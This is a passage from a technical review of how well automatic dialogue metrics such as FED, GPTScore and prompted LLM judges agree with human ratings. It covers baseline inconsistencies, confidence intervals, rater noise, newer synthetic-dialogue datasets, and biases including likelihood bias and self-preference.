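Text-davinci-003 does worse than text-davinci-001 on all ten dialogue-level criteria and on seven of the eight turn-level ones, the exception being fluency, where it leads 0.367 to 0.160. Fu and colleagues write that the average gap is 40.8 points at the turn level and 5.5 at the dialogue level, but their table shows the reverse, with a gap of 40.8 at the dialogue level (54.3 − 13.5) and 5.5 at the turn level (38.3 − 32.8). Both the preprint and the published version contain this mistake. It could lead readers who evaluate synthetic dialogue to conclude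 that the choice of model makes little difference when scoring whole conversations, when it makes more difference there than when scoring single responses.

### Why text-davinci-003 may have done worse

Fu and colleagues describe text-davinci-003 as tuned on human feedback, meaning that OpenAI trained it further using people's judgements of its output. They say they cannot explain its poor results unless OpenAI discloses more about the models and their training. The two models may also differ in other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback.

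Text-davinci-003 does not seem to be a poor judge of text in general. Fu and colleagues found that it did significantly better than text-davinci-001 on news summaries. On SummEval, with an instruction, it did better on coherence (0.434 to 0.401) and relevance (0.381 to 0.343), and slightly worse on consistency and fluency.

GPTScore uses the likelihood of the text to score summaries, but for whole dialogues it uses the probability of "Yes", which also depends on how the model words its answers. A model with more training in following instructions might be more likely to begin with "(a)", the label of the yes option, which could make the raw probability of "Yes" low even for an excellent dialogue.

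Tuning might also make a model more certain of its first word. If text-davinci-003 gave "Yes" a probability between 0.990 and 0.999 for nearly every dialogue, the ranking would depend on tiny differences. The order could still be right, but irrelevant details, such as the formatting or length of the conversation, could more easily change it.

The small gap at the turn level is harder to explain this way, because the prompts that Fu and colleagues list for single responses also end in "Answer: Yes." But the paper's main text may imply that they scored single responses by the likelihood of the response itself. If so, text-davinci-003 did badly only where the score was the probability of "Yes."

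Comparing the probabilities of "Yes", "No", "(a)" and "(b)" would have tested these explanations, but OpenAI has withdrawn both models. Whatever the cause, a team that replaces its scoring model has to repeat the comparison with human ratings.

### The same baseline with different results

Fu and colleagues include FED and DynaEval in their table as baselines. Their FED figures often differ greatly from those Mehri and Eskenazi published. The next table compares the two sets of figures and also gives DynaEval results from three papers.

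| Criterion | FED, original | FED in GPTScore paper | DynaEval, original | DynaEval in GPTScore paper | DynaEval in SelF-Eval paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.251 | 0.257 | 0.423 | 0.437 | 0.424 |
| Diversity | 0.420 | 0.137 | 0.332 | 0.378 | 0.342 |
| Consistency | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0.352 | 0.367 | 0.326 |
| Topic depth | 0.476 | 0.109 | 0.439 | 0.498 | 0.375 |
| Understanding | 0.306 | -0.003 | 0.361 | 0.365 | 0.373 |
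| Informativeness | 0.288 | 0.429 | 0.396 | 0.426 | 0.302 |
| Average of ten criteria | 0.274 | 0.204 | 0.379 | 0.398 | 0.351 |

Using 100 conversations instead of 124 can't account for the differences in FED's results. A random sample of that size would typically shift a correlation by about 0.04, but FED's correlation drops by 0.28 for diversity and 0.37 for depth. DynaEval's figures in the GPTScore paper are all within 0.06 of the originals, as one would expect from sampling.

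A different implementation of FED is more likely. The three largest drops are all on criteria with only complaints, where the probability of the conversation itself dominates the score. Three of the four criteria that also have praise went up. This pattern would fit a version of FED that treats the conversation's probability differently, for instance by leaving it out. This is a guess, because coherence and consistency also have only complaints but barely changed. Fu and colleagues describe DynaEval but not FED in their list of scoring models.

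GPTScore's lead over FED depends on which FED results serve as the baseline. For diversity, text-davinci-001 leads by 0.49 over the FED result in the GPTScore paper, but by 0.21 over the original FED result. Four of the five GPT-3 models have a higher dialogue-level average than FED does in the GPTScore paper, but only two beat the original FED average, one of them (text-curie-001) by just 0.012.

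Other papers handle the baseline in other ways:

- *DynaEval* takes the best of FED's four published results for each criterion. This is generous to FED, but no single version of DialoGPT achieves all of those results, and one could pick the best version for each criterion only after seeing the human ratings.
- Ma and colleagues use the figures for the 762M version developed from GPT-2, but they retrained DynaEval on different conversations. Its overall correlation dropped from 0.482 to 0.428 at the dialogue level and from 0.264 to 0.207 at the turn level.
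- *DEnsity* (2023), which introduced another dialogue metric, copies the overall results for FED and DynaEval from the original papers.
- *Bipartite-play Dialogue Collection for Practical Automatic Evaluation of Dialogue Systems* (2022) applies FED to its own conversations with a 9-billion-parameter version of Blender and some additional follow-ups. It reports some correlation with human ratings when using only the complaints.

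These choices can reverse a ranking. In the DynaEval paper, DynaEval beats FED on overall dialogue quality by 0.482 to 0.443. In the SelF-Eval paper, FED comes first with 0.443, followed by SelF-Eval with 0.435 and the retrained DynaEval with 0.428. Yeh and colleagues ran the released versions of many metrics and found DynaEval well ahead of FED. Researchers who claim that a new metric "outperforms FED" therefore need to specify the scoring model, the follow-ups and whether they ran FED or copied its results.

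### How precise the correlations are

Even without these differences, the estimates would be rough because the dataset is small. A standard way to estimate the uncertainty of a correlation ρ is to convert it to

*z* = ½ ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3) for *n* conversations. One then adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors and converts the two results back. For FED's coherence result, *z* is 0.256 and the standard error is 1/√121, or 0.091. The 95% interval for *z* runs from 0.078 to 0.435, which corresponds to correlations from 0.08 to 0.41. The same calculation gives these intervals for other results:

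| Metric | Criterion | Conversations | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FED | Coherence | 124 | 0.251 | 0.08 to 0.41 |
| FED | Diversity | 124 | 0.420 | 0.26 to 0.56 |
| FED | Consistency | 124 | 0.116 | -0.06 to 0.29 |
| DynaEval | Consistency | 124 | 0.352 | 0.19 to 0.50 |
| GPTScore, text-davinci-001 | Coherence | 100 | 0.569 | 0.42 to 0.69 |
| GPTScore, text-davinci-001 | Diversity | 100 | 0.628 | 0.49 to 0.73 |
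| GPTScore, text-davinci-001 | Consistency | 100 | 0.329 | 0.14 to 0.49 |
| GPTScore, text-davinci-003 | Coherence | 100 | 0.134 | -0.06 to 0.32 |
| GPTScore, text-davinci-003 | Diversity | 100 | -0.066 | -0.26 to 0.13 |
| GPTScore, text-davinci-003 | Consistency | 100 | 0.181 | -0.02 to 0.36 |

FED's coherence score could be almost unrelated to people's ratings, or it could agree with them about as well as DynaEval does. The gaps between the two davinci models on coherence and diversity are too large to be due to chance. On consistency, the intervals overlap so much that either model could be better.

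One metric can be better than another even if their confidence intervals overlap. Both metrics scored many of the same conversations, so an unusual sample may push both correlations in the same direction, and the difference between them can be more certain than either one. Researchers can measure how much the difference varies by bootstrapping, which means drawing conversations at random with replacement, recomputing both correlations, and repeating this thousands of times. Without such a test, a lead as small as DynaEval's 0.039 over FED on overall quality is weak evidence that DynaEval is the better metric.

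### What disagreement among raters can explain

Consistency is the dialogue-level criterion on which the raters agreed least, and a metric can't match ratings perfectly if the ratings are noisy. *DynaEval* treats the agreement figures, 0.562 for consistency and 0.809 for coherence, as upper limits. But those figures compare one worker with an average, so a metric could exceed them by matching the average better than a typical worker does.

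One can estimate the real limit on a metric's correlation with the average rating by assuming that all five workers were equally reliable and made independent errors. The estimate depends on how Mehri and Eskenazi calculated agreement, which they describe in two ways. If they compared each worker with the average of the others, a perfect metric would correlate at about 0.89 with the average consistency rating. If the average included the worker's own rating, the limit would be about 0.68. For coherence, the limits are 0.96 and 0.93. These estimates may be too high because removing outliers makes the workers look more reliable than they were.

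Tied ratings lower the limit further. The average consistency rating over all 124 conversations is about 0.91 out of 1, so more than half of them must have had a perfect rating. If a share *p* of the conversations have the same human rating and the rest are all different, a metric that gives every conversation a different score can't have a correlation above √(1 − *p*³). This limit is 0.94 if half the ratings are tied and 0.70 if 80% are.

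Even so, noisy ratings explain little of FED's poor result. Correcting for noise by dividing its correlation of 0.116 by the lower limit of 0.68 raises it only to 0.17. Other metrics also correlated much more strongly with consistency ratings from the same dataset, with DynaEval reaching 0.352, SelF-Eval 0.347 and GPTScore with text-davinci-001 0.329.

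## Whether the agreement holds for newer dialogues

Fu and colleagues tested GPTScore's dialogue prompts only on the FED dataset, whose two chatbots date from 2020 or earlier. Current models make different mistakes, mostly contradictions, repetition, lapses of common sense and replies too generic to be useful. They seldom write broken sentences or irrelevant replies. Most of their dialogues also get ratings near the top of the scale, which lowers correlations even for a good metric.

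Researchers have tested FED on several other sets of older dialogues, mostly with poor results. The main studies of newer dialogues tested prompted judges or trained models instead of FED and GPTScore, so they show how hard these dialogues are to rate, but not how well the two metrics would rate them.

### FED on ten datasets

In 2021, Yeh and colleagues ran 23 metrics, including FED, on ten sets of human-rated dialogue. GPTScore did not exist yet. The table gives the rank correlation between FED's scores and human ratings. Most of the ratings are for overall quality, but in HolisticEval-DailyDialog people rated only coherence.

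| Dataset | Level | Items | FED's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FED dataset | Dialogue | 125 | 0.320 |
| DSTC9 | Dialogue | 2,200 | 0.120 |
| HolisticEval-DailyDialog | Turn | 200 | 0.507 |
| PredictiveEngage-DailyDialog | Turn | 600 | 0.159 |
| FED dataset | Turn | 375 | 0.095 |
| GRADE-DailyDialog | Turn | 300 | 0.064 |
| USR-PersonaChat | Turn | 240 | 0.000 |
| GRADE-EmpatheticDialogue | Turn | 300 | -0.044 |
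| GRADE-ConvAI2 | Turn | 600 | -0.072 |
| DSTC6 | Turn | 40,000 | -0.083 |
| USR-TopicalChat | Turn | 300 | -0.135 |

The four values closest to zero are not reliably different from zero. FED did well on single responses only in HolisticEval-DailyDialog, where an early neural network replied to a single remark. But FED does not always do well on replies from weak models, since its correlation was zero on PersonaChat, where simple models also generated the replies.

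The two results for whole conversations matter more for synthetic data. On FED's own dataset, Yeh and colleagues got a correlation of 0.320, lower than the 0.443 that Mehri and Eskenazi reported. On DSTC9, which has conversations with 20 systems, most of them more advanced, FED reached 0.120. DynaEval fell even further, from 0.547 to 0.101. The best metric on DSTC9, FlowScore, reached only 0.140, so the conversations themselves must be hard to rate. Their length, 27 utterances on average, is probably not FED's main problem, because its correlations rose with longer contexts. Yeh and colleagues point out that responses are easier to tell apart when some come from weak systems that make simple mistakes.

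Metrics rank systems better than they score individual conversations, because averaging over many conversations reduces noise. Across the 20 DSTC9 systems, FlowScore's correlation with human ratings was 0.900. FED's was 0.391, which is not reliably above zero with so few systems.

### A wider test of yes-probabilities

GPTScore scores a whole dialogue by the probability of the answer "Yes". In *xDial-Eval*, Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2023) tested a similar method on 8,691 dialogues from six human-rated datasets. They asked open-weight models whether each dialogue was coherent and used the normalised probability of "Yes" as the score. They did not test FED or GPTScore itself, and these dialogues also come from older chatbots.

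In English, LLaMA-7B's scores had an average linear correlation of 0.190 with human ratings of coherence. Alpaca-7B, the same model after training to follow instructions, reached 0.441. That was slightly better than ChatGPT's 0.419, which came from written ratings because its probabilities were not available. But in Fu and colleagues' experiments, the more heavily tuned text-davinci-003 did much worse than text-davinci-001. Normalising may partly explain the difference.

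Alpaca's advantage did not hold in every language. Zhang and colleagues translated the dialogues into nine other languages, and Alpaca's correlation dropped to 0.208 in Hindi and 0.268 in Korean. Over all ten languages, ChatGPT had the higher correlation, at 0.376 to Alpaca's 0.336.

### How a narrow range of quality lowers correlation

Suppose that a metric rates five dialogues on the same scale as people do, but with errors of up to 0.3 points. In this invented example, the errors are the same for both sets of dialogues, and only the spread of quality differs:

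| Error | Human rating, wide range | Metric | Human rating, narrow range | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| -0.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| +0.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| -0.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

In the wide range, the metric ranks the dialogues correctly, so its rank correlation is 1. In the narrow range, Σ*d*² is 14 and the rank correlation is only 0.3, although the metric is equally accurate in both ranges.

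For linear correlation, there is a simple formula. If the errors are unrelated to quality, the correlation is

σ_q / √(σ_q² + σ_e²),

where σ_q is the standard deviation of quality and σ_e that of the errors. With both at 1, the correlation is 0.71. If the spread of quality shrinks to 0.25 and the errors stay the same, it falls to 0.24.

*ES-MemEval* (2026), a test of chatbots that give emotional support, compared a prompted judge with human ratings of dialogues from two versions of a chatbot. The judge's rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.61 for the first version and 0.20 for the second, a difference that the researchers attribute mainly to human ratings clustering at the top of the scale. The judge's scores were still closer to the human ratings on the second version. They matched exactly 86.7% of the time, compared with 70% for the first, and the average error was 0.17 points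 instead of 0.40.

A deliberately wide range of quality has the opposite effect. In *Dialogue You Can Trust*, Ebubechukwu, Takeuchi and colleagues (2024) at Honda's research institutes had GPT-4o write six group discussions and then continue each with a remark at a set level of quality, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20. At 0% coherence, a speaker in a discussion of AI ethics asks whether the others know that dolphins sometimes sleep with one eye open. The researchers had 33 people rate the remarks and prompted GPT-4o to judge them too. They did not test FED or GPTScore.

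The average ratings from people and GPT-4o had a linear correlation of 0.99 for coherence and 0.87 for concreteness, the lowest of the four criteria. These figures are weak evidence about ordinary synthetic dialogues, which, unlike the material rated here, rarely mention dolphins. They also compare averages over several raters, with only six pairs of averages per criterion, judging by the published significance tests. For innovation, GPT-4o's ratings differed significantly from people's despite a correlation of 0.95.

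### The faults that remain in SODA

SODA is a collection of about 1.5 million dialogues written by GPT-3.5. Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie (2024), in *Soda-Eval*, read 100 of them and compared the faults with those that Finch and colleagues had found in chatbots from before 2022:

| Fault | SODA | Older chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 47% |
| Coherence | 14% | 15% |
| Common sense | 12% | 28% |
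| Repetition | 8% | 7% |
| Relevance | 0% | 48% |
| Fluency | 0% | 1% |

The newer dialogues improve on the older chatbots mainly in relevance. Broken sentences were already rare in the older chatbots, and incoherence and repetition are about as common as before. "Coherence" here includes consistency, so a reply that contradicts or ignores earlier information counts as incoherent. In one dialogue, a speaker who is moving abroad says the two speakers will still be close together. Speakers contradicted their partners as often as themselves.

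Mendonça and colleagues then had GPT-4 label 10,000 SODA dialogues, containing 122,648 responses, for faults and overall quality. This cost about 13 cents per dialogue, or about a cent per response. Paying a person would cost an estimated 30 cents per response. GPT-4 found no fault in 74.6% of the responses. The most common faults were incoherence (6.9%) and lack of engagement (6.5%), which mostly meant unhelpful or generic replies such as "ok" or "sure".

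GPT-4 gave 80.7% of the responses the top score of 5. Because so many ratings are tied, a metric that gives every response a different score, as FED and GPTScore usually do, could not have a correlation with them above about 0.69. A prompted judge that gives whole-number scores does not have this limit, because it can also give those responses tied scores.

Three annotators all checked the same small sample of fault labels and on average considered 86% of them correct. Five others rated 100 responses for overall quality, and GPT-4's scores correlated with their average at 0.73. The correlation rose to 0.82 after these raters saw the faults GPT-4 had listed and could revise their ratings. The higher correlation is weaker evidence because GPT-4's list had by then influenced the raters.

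GPT-4's labels can be debatable, as in the paper's lead example. A woman worries she may not find a new job that pays as much as her current one, then says her current job doesn't pay that well. GPT-4 labels this a contradiction and gives the response a 2, but the two statements can both be true.

The researchers also used the labels to test other evaluators. The next table compares rank correlations for overall quality on Soda-Eval and on single responses in the FED dataset.

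| Evaluator | FED dataset (human labels) | Soda-Eval (GPT-4 labels) |
|---|---|---|
| UniEval | 0.323 | 0.130 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 0.319 | 0.228 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.449 | 0.297 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.504 | 0.305 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.560 | 0.298 |

All five evaluators, the trained metric UniEval and four prompted judges, did worse on the newer dialogues. The drop could come from subtler faults, tied scores or different rating guidelines, and the comparison cannot separate these. The Soda-Eval figures also measure agreement with GPT-4, not with people. Further training on GPT-4's labels made Phi-3-mini rate more like GPT-4, raising its correlation on Soda-Eval to 0.594. The training helped less on the human-rated FED responses, where the correlation rose from 0.449 to 0.491.

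All the models missed many cases of incoherence, lack of common sense and lack of engagement, but the cases they did report were usually real.

### Prompted judges on synthetic dialogues in six languages

In *MEDAL*, Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie (2025) built a set of synthetic dialogues with human labels. One model played a user with an invented situation, persona and mood, while another played the chatbot without seeing that background. A third model checked the user's turns and sent unsuitable ones back for rewriting. With eight open-weight chatbots and six languages, this produced 38,400 dialogues, of which 35,927 passed an automatic filter.

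GPT-4.1 labelled all of these for eight faults and overall quality. More than 80% received a 5 in every language except German (70%), and none received a 1. To avoid a test set of mostly excellent dialogues, the researchers chose 100 per language with a balance of faults and scores. People then labelled those 600, with two annotators each for English, Chinese, French and Portuguese, and one each for German and Spanish.

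Six prompted judges rated the same dialogues. FED and GPTScore were not among the methods tested.

| Judge | Rank correlation with human ratings of overall quality |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.466 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.447 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.408 |
| o3 | 0.398 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.356 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.297 |

GPT-4.1 may have had an advantage because its labels determined which faulty dialogues entered the test, so faults it tends to miss are probably underrepresented.

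One English dialogue shows how a fluent reply can mislead a judge. The user asks for recent data on global religious trends, and the chatbot asks whether the user has seen any figures. When the user then asks about the reasons for the trend, the chatbot offers sympathy and suggests other forms of spirituality. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the chatbot 5, with the explanation that it had addressed the user's questions effectively. The human rating was 3.5, with a note that the chatbot had not answered the question. Mendonça and colleagues add that user turns generated by a model seldom include complaints about bad replies, so judges don't get a cue that real conversations often contain.

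### Finding rare faults

A judge can seem good at finding faults because faults are rare. If 5 dialogues in 100 contain a contradiction, a judge that never reports one is right 95% of the time. Researchers therefore often use F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of reported faults that are real) and recall (the share of real faults that the judge reports). This judge's F1 is 0.97 for dialogues without a contradiction but 0 for those with one.

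The weakest judges in MEDAL came close to this pattern. For common sense and empathy, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had F1 scores above 0.95 for dialogues without the fault and below 0.20 for dialogues with it. Even the best judges scored below 0.4 at detecting failures of empathy, common sense or relevance. They were also worse than people at detecting incoherence, which in MEDAL includes self-contradiction.

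Human annotators disagreed about these faults too. Mendonça and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Alpha ranged from 0.24 in Portuguese to 0.59 in English for incoherence, and from 0.28 to 0.40 for repetition. Agreement was much higher for factual errors (0.74 to 0.84), which annotators could look up.

Prompted judges looked better in the second experiment by Ebubechukwu and colleagues at Honda, but it measured accuracy instead of F1. The researchers had GPT-4o look for seven kinds of fault in 108 human–chatbot dialogues with labels from two people. People were slightly, but not significantly, more accurate than GPT-4o on self-contradiction, and about equally accurate on redundancy. However, when the two people disagreed, the researchers used whichever label matched GPT-4o's answer, so GPT-4o could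 not be wrong in those cases if the label was yes-or-no.

### A competition with current chatbots

Human ratings of more recent chatbots come from a 2025 competition, DSTC12. Students chatted with an assigned bot for about 15 turns and then filled in a survey (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track*). Entrants developed their methods on 185 conversations from 2023 and 2024. The test used 120 conversations from late 2024 with six bots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Entrants could use only open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters. They submitted prompted judges and trained models, not FED or GPTScore.

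The organisers' baseline, a prompted Llama-3-8B, averaged a correlation of 0.168 over ten criteria, higher than either team. It did best on repetition (0.385) and overall quality (0.377), and reached 0.234 on relevance. The criteria did not include coherence or consistency.

The average is inflated because the scoring dropped the minus signs from negative correlations, so an evaluator could gain credit for ranking conversations backwards. With the signs restored, the baseline's average drops to 0.122. The two teams' best entries fall from 0.150 and 0.136 to 0.060 and 0.090, which reverses their order. The automatic scores also favoured Mistral's bot, while people ranked it much lower. Mendonça and colleagues think this disagreement is probably why correlations fell so much between the development and test sets.

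Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting*, trained a model to predict the ratings, using the FED dataset as extra training data. On conversations held back from the development set, its predictions reached correlations of 0.79 for relevance, 0.79 for proactivity and 0.75 for repetition. On the test set, these fell to -0.10, 0.08 and 0.14. The team suspects that the model had learned peculiarities of the small development set. Other possible reasons they give are that each conversation had only one rater and that some rating scales had changed from 0–100 to 1–10.

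Elizabeth and colleagues also show that the newer conversations are much longer. The bots' turns averaged 193 words in the test set, compared with 12 for the systems in the FED dataset. Counting both speakers, a typical test conversation has roughly 5,000 words and a typical FED conversation about 110. DialoGPT can process at most 1,024 tokens, so the original FED metric could not process a whole test conversation at once. Even with a larger scoring model, a 10-token complaint would make up less than 0.2% of the text and barely affect an average over all tokens.

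### Prompted judges in 2026

Newer judges sometimes agree with people very well. Five studies compared prompted judges with human ratings, though none tested FED or GPTScore. *MultiTalk* (2026) covers long spoken conversations with several speakers, and *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) covers conversations between coding agents and programmers played by a model. *ToolTurns* (2026) tests agents that use software tools, and *CIRCLED* (2026) introduces generated dialogues about searching for images. In *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), judges graded spoken replies against a written rubric for each item.

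Some of these studies use Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two raters give the same label, corrected for chance. The weighted version counts near misses as partial agreement. Neither is directly comparable with a rank correlation.

| Study | What the judge rated | Measure | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MultiTalk* | Final score | Rank correlation | 0.898 |
| *Audio MultiChallenge* | Rubric items | Kappa | 0.765 to 0.873 |
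| *Dialogue SWE-Bench* | Naturalness | Weighted kappa | 0.70 |
| *Dialogue SWE-Bench* | Coherence | Weighted kappa | 0.51 |
| *CIRCLED* | Overall quality | Rank correlation | 0.65 |
| *ToolTurns* | Five aspects of dialogue quality | Weighted kappa | 0.53 |

Gemma-4-31B, which rated 100 samples from five speech models, has the highest rank correlation. If those models differ greatly in quality, their samples would be easier to rank. Specific rubrics probably helped in *Audio MultiChallenge*, since checking a stated requirement is easier than rating a whole conversation for coherence.

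Judges again did better at comparing systems than at rating single dialogues. In *Dialogue SWE-Bench*, the coherence judge agreed only moderately with people on 360 dialogues. But when people's ratings showed a significant difference between two systems, it picked the same winner 84.3% of the time. In *CIRCLED*, the judge ranked four sources of dialogue in the same order as people did. One of the four consisted of unrelated single exchanges strung together, which must have made the ranking easier.

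Some models still have difficulty judging consistency. In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026), five doctoral students rated 54 continuations of conversations, some written by people and some by versions of GPT-4.1. o4-mini's consistency ratings correlated with the students' at 0.546, but Claude Opus 4's correlated at only 0.223. A team therefore can't assume that every capable model will be a good judge.

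Agreement also depends on the criterion. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5's agreement on 50 samples was only 0.34 for intentionality and 0.35 for style, even after extensive work on the prompt, but above 0.5 for similarity of meaning and completeness of information. Lack of empathy was one of the hardest faults to detect in MEDAL, yet empathy was among the criteria with the strongest agreement in *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), where GPT-4o and three trained annotators used the same rubric.

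A judge that agrees with human ratings of dialogue may still fail to identify the most useful system. In *ToolTurns*, agents' scores for dialogue quality had a rank correlation of just 0.23 with how often they completed the user's task.

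## What moves the scores besides quality

A dialogue's score can also depend on how common its wording is, which model wrote it, how the question is phrased and how the transcript is formatted. Researchers have measured only some of these effects on FED or GPTScore. Much of the evidence comes from prompted judges or from other kinds of text, such as news summaries.

| Influence | Tested on FED or GPTScore | Tested on other evaluators |
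|---|---|---|
| Probability of the text | No | Prompted judges, on single sentences |
| Shared model family | GPTScore, on summaries | Prompted judges, on summaries and answers to instructions |
| Wording of prompts | Both, on dialogues | Prompted judges and a trained metric |
| Defects in the dialogue | No | Yes-probabilities, prompted judges and a trained metric |

### Likelihood bias

Likelihood bias is the tendency to overrate text that the scoring model assigns a high probability and underrate text that it assigns a low one. It raises the score of a stock reply such as "That sounds great, thanks!" and lowers the score of an original joke, regardless of their quality. Word order alone can change a sentence's probability without changing its meaning.

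Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, measured the tendency to overrate more likely texts in two prompted judges, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-13B. They computed each text's log-likelihood, put the judge and human scores on the same scale, and subtracted the human score from the judge's. Their BiasScore is the rank correlation between the log-likelihood and that difference. A BiasScore of 0 means the judge's errors are unrelated to likelihood, and a BiasScore of 1 means that the more likely a text is, the higher the judge scores it relative to humans.

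The texts were sentences describing database entries and corrected versions of ungrammatical sentences, not dialogues.

| Task and criterion | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions, relevance | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Descriptions, coverage of the data | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Descriptions, fluency | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Descriptions, all criteria | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Corrections, all criteria | 0.43 | 0.21 |

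The bias was weaker for fluency, which depends on the text alone, than for relevance and coverage, which also depend on the input. If dialogue follows the same pattern, the bias would affect coherence and consistency, which depend on earlier turns, more than fluency. GPT-3.5's interface did not provide the likelihoods, so Ohi and colleagues used Llama's for both judges. A judge can therefore favour text to which a different model assigns high probability.

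To reduce the bias, they replaced the eight randomly chosen examples in the prompt with the training texts that showed the bias most strongly, along with their human scores. On the descriptions, Llama's overall BiasScore fell from 0.17 to 0.02, and GPT-3.5's from 0.38 to 0.32. GPT-3.5's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.48 to 0.58. However, GPT-3.5's bias on fluency rose slightly, and most of the changes on corrected sentences were not statistically significant. The method also needs human ratings, and eight dialogues take up far more of the prompt than eight sentences.

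For GPTScore, one can estimate the bias from the formula. Suppose that the score is simply the log-likelihood of the text, that it has the same spread as the human ratings, and that its linear correlation with them is *r*. Its correlation with its own errors is then

√((1 − *r*) / 2).

When *r* is 0.4, the formula gives a bias of 0.55, higher than Ohi and colleagues found for either judge. The formula does not apply when GPTScore uses the probability of "Yes", as it does for whole dialogues, and the bias could then be closer to that of a prompted judge.

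FED probably has the opposite bias on criteria it scores using only complaints. If those scores are mean token losses, FED overrates improbable text, and the same calculation with FED's coherence correlation of 0.251 gives about -0.61.

### Self-preference

A model writing at a low temperature mostly picks the tokens to which it assigns the highest probability. If the same model then scores the text by its likelihood, the text has an advantage unrelated to its quality. Suppose two models write equally good replies, and each assigns a typical probability of 0.6 to the tokens in its own reply and 0.4 to those in the other's. The mean token losses are 0.51 and 0.92, so each model ranks its own reply first. On FED's complaint-only criteria, each would rank its own reply last.

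In the G-Eval paper, Liu and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 favours model-written text. They used news articles with one summary by a freelance writer and one by GPT-3.5, and grouped the pairs by which summary people preferred. GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5's summaries a higher average rating in every group, even where people preferred the writer's. The gaps were small, with all averages between about 3.75 and 4 out of 5.

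Liu and colleagues suggest that the two GPT models may use similar criteria for a good summary. They also point out that people hardly agreed on which summary was better (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07), so the groups are unreliable. They did not include a judge from another company, so the result could reflect a preference for machine-written text in general.

Liu, Moosavi and Lin (*LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, 2023) tested GPTScore and similar likelihood-based metrics. They had BART, T5, GPT-2, GPT-3, FLAN-T5 and Cohere models summarise 500 articles from each of two news collections, then used the same models to score all the summaries. The models tended to score their own summaries highest, especially when the writing and scoring models matched in size and training. The effect was stronger when the models scored without a reference summary, and teams also score synthetic dialogue without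 references.

This pattern is hard to explain by quality, since a model that wrote better summaries should get high scores from every scorer. Liu, Moosavi and Lin also found that most GPTScore and BART-based scorers favoured longer summaries, which is unexpected for a score that sums log-probabilities. They recommend against scoring text with the model that wrote it.

For prompted judges, separating self-preference from real quality takes more work. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, asked models to choose between their own response and another model's. They compared each judge's verdicts with those of a panel of three other models, which agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 test pairs. Here are the results for four models whose opponent was Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct:

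| Judge | Own win rate according to itself | Own win rate according to the panel | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 52.3% | 54.5% | -2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 62.8% | 60.2% | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 53.8% | 49.0% | 4.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.0% | 92.4% | 0.6 |

QwQ chose its own response 93% of the time, but the panel agreed almost every time. Small models chose their own responses much more often than the panel did, by 41.7 percentage points for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. Chen and colleagues count this difference as self-preference, but poor judgment could also produce it. A judge that chose at random would pick its own response 50% of the time, so if the panel picked that response only 8% of the time, the difference would be 42 points.

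*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a test that avoids this problem. The test compares how often a judge favours its own wrong answer with how often it favours a wrong answer from a model of similar ability, and counts only the excess as self-preference.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten judges showed no significant self-preference on any criterion after such controls. The raw gap came from differences in quality and from two judges that gave inflated ratings and barely distinguished good work from bad. For example, Kimi K2.6 had the largest raw gap, but nearly every other judge also rated its work highly. The judges varied considerably, so an average near zero does not show that every judge is free of self-preference.

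Choosing a judge other than the model that wrote the dialogues may not prevent favouritism. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies preference within model families, using judges that never score their own output, and cites evidence that judges also favour models that behave similarly. Chen and colleagues found that style plays a part. When another model rewrote both responses in the same style, Llama-3.1-8B's difference dropped from 18.7 to 7.2 points.

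*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends reserving one model family for evaluation, or using a panel of judges and excluding the vote of any judge related to the system under test. A team that has to use a related scoring model can at least check whether an unrelated one ranks the generators in the same order. Readers also need to know which scoring model was used. Suresh and colleagues do not name theirs, so readers cannot tell whether a related scorer contributed to LLaMA-3's lead on GPTScore.

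### The wording of instructions and examples

FED's agreement with human ratings depends on which follow-up utterances are chosen, and GPTScore's depends on how the question is phrased. Prompted judges are also sensitive to wording. When Liu and colleagues removed the description from G-Eval's prompt, GPT-4's average correlation with human ratings of news summaries fell from 0.514 to 0.479, and its correlation for consistency fell from 0.507 to 0.421. Removing the evaluation steps that GPT-4 had written for itself lowered the average only to 0.500.

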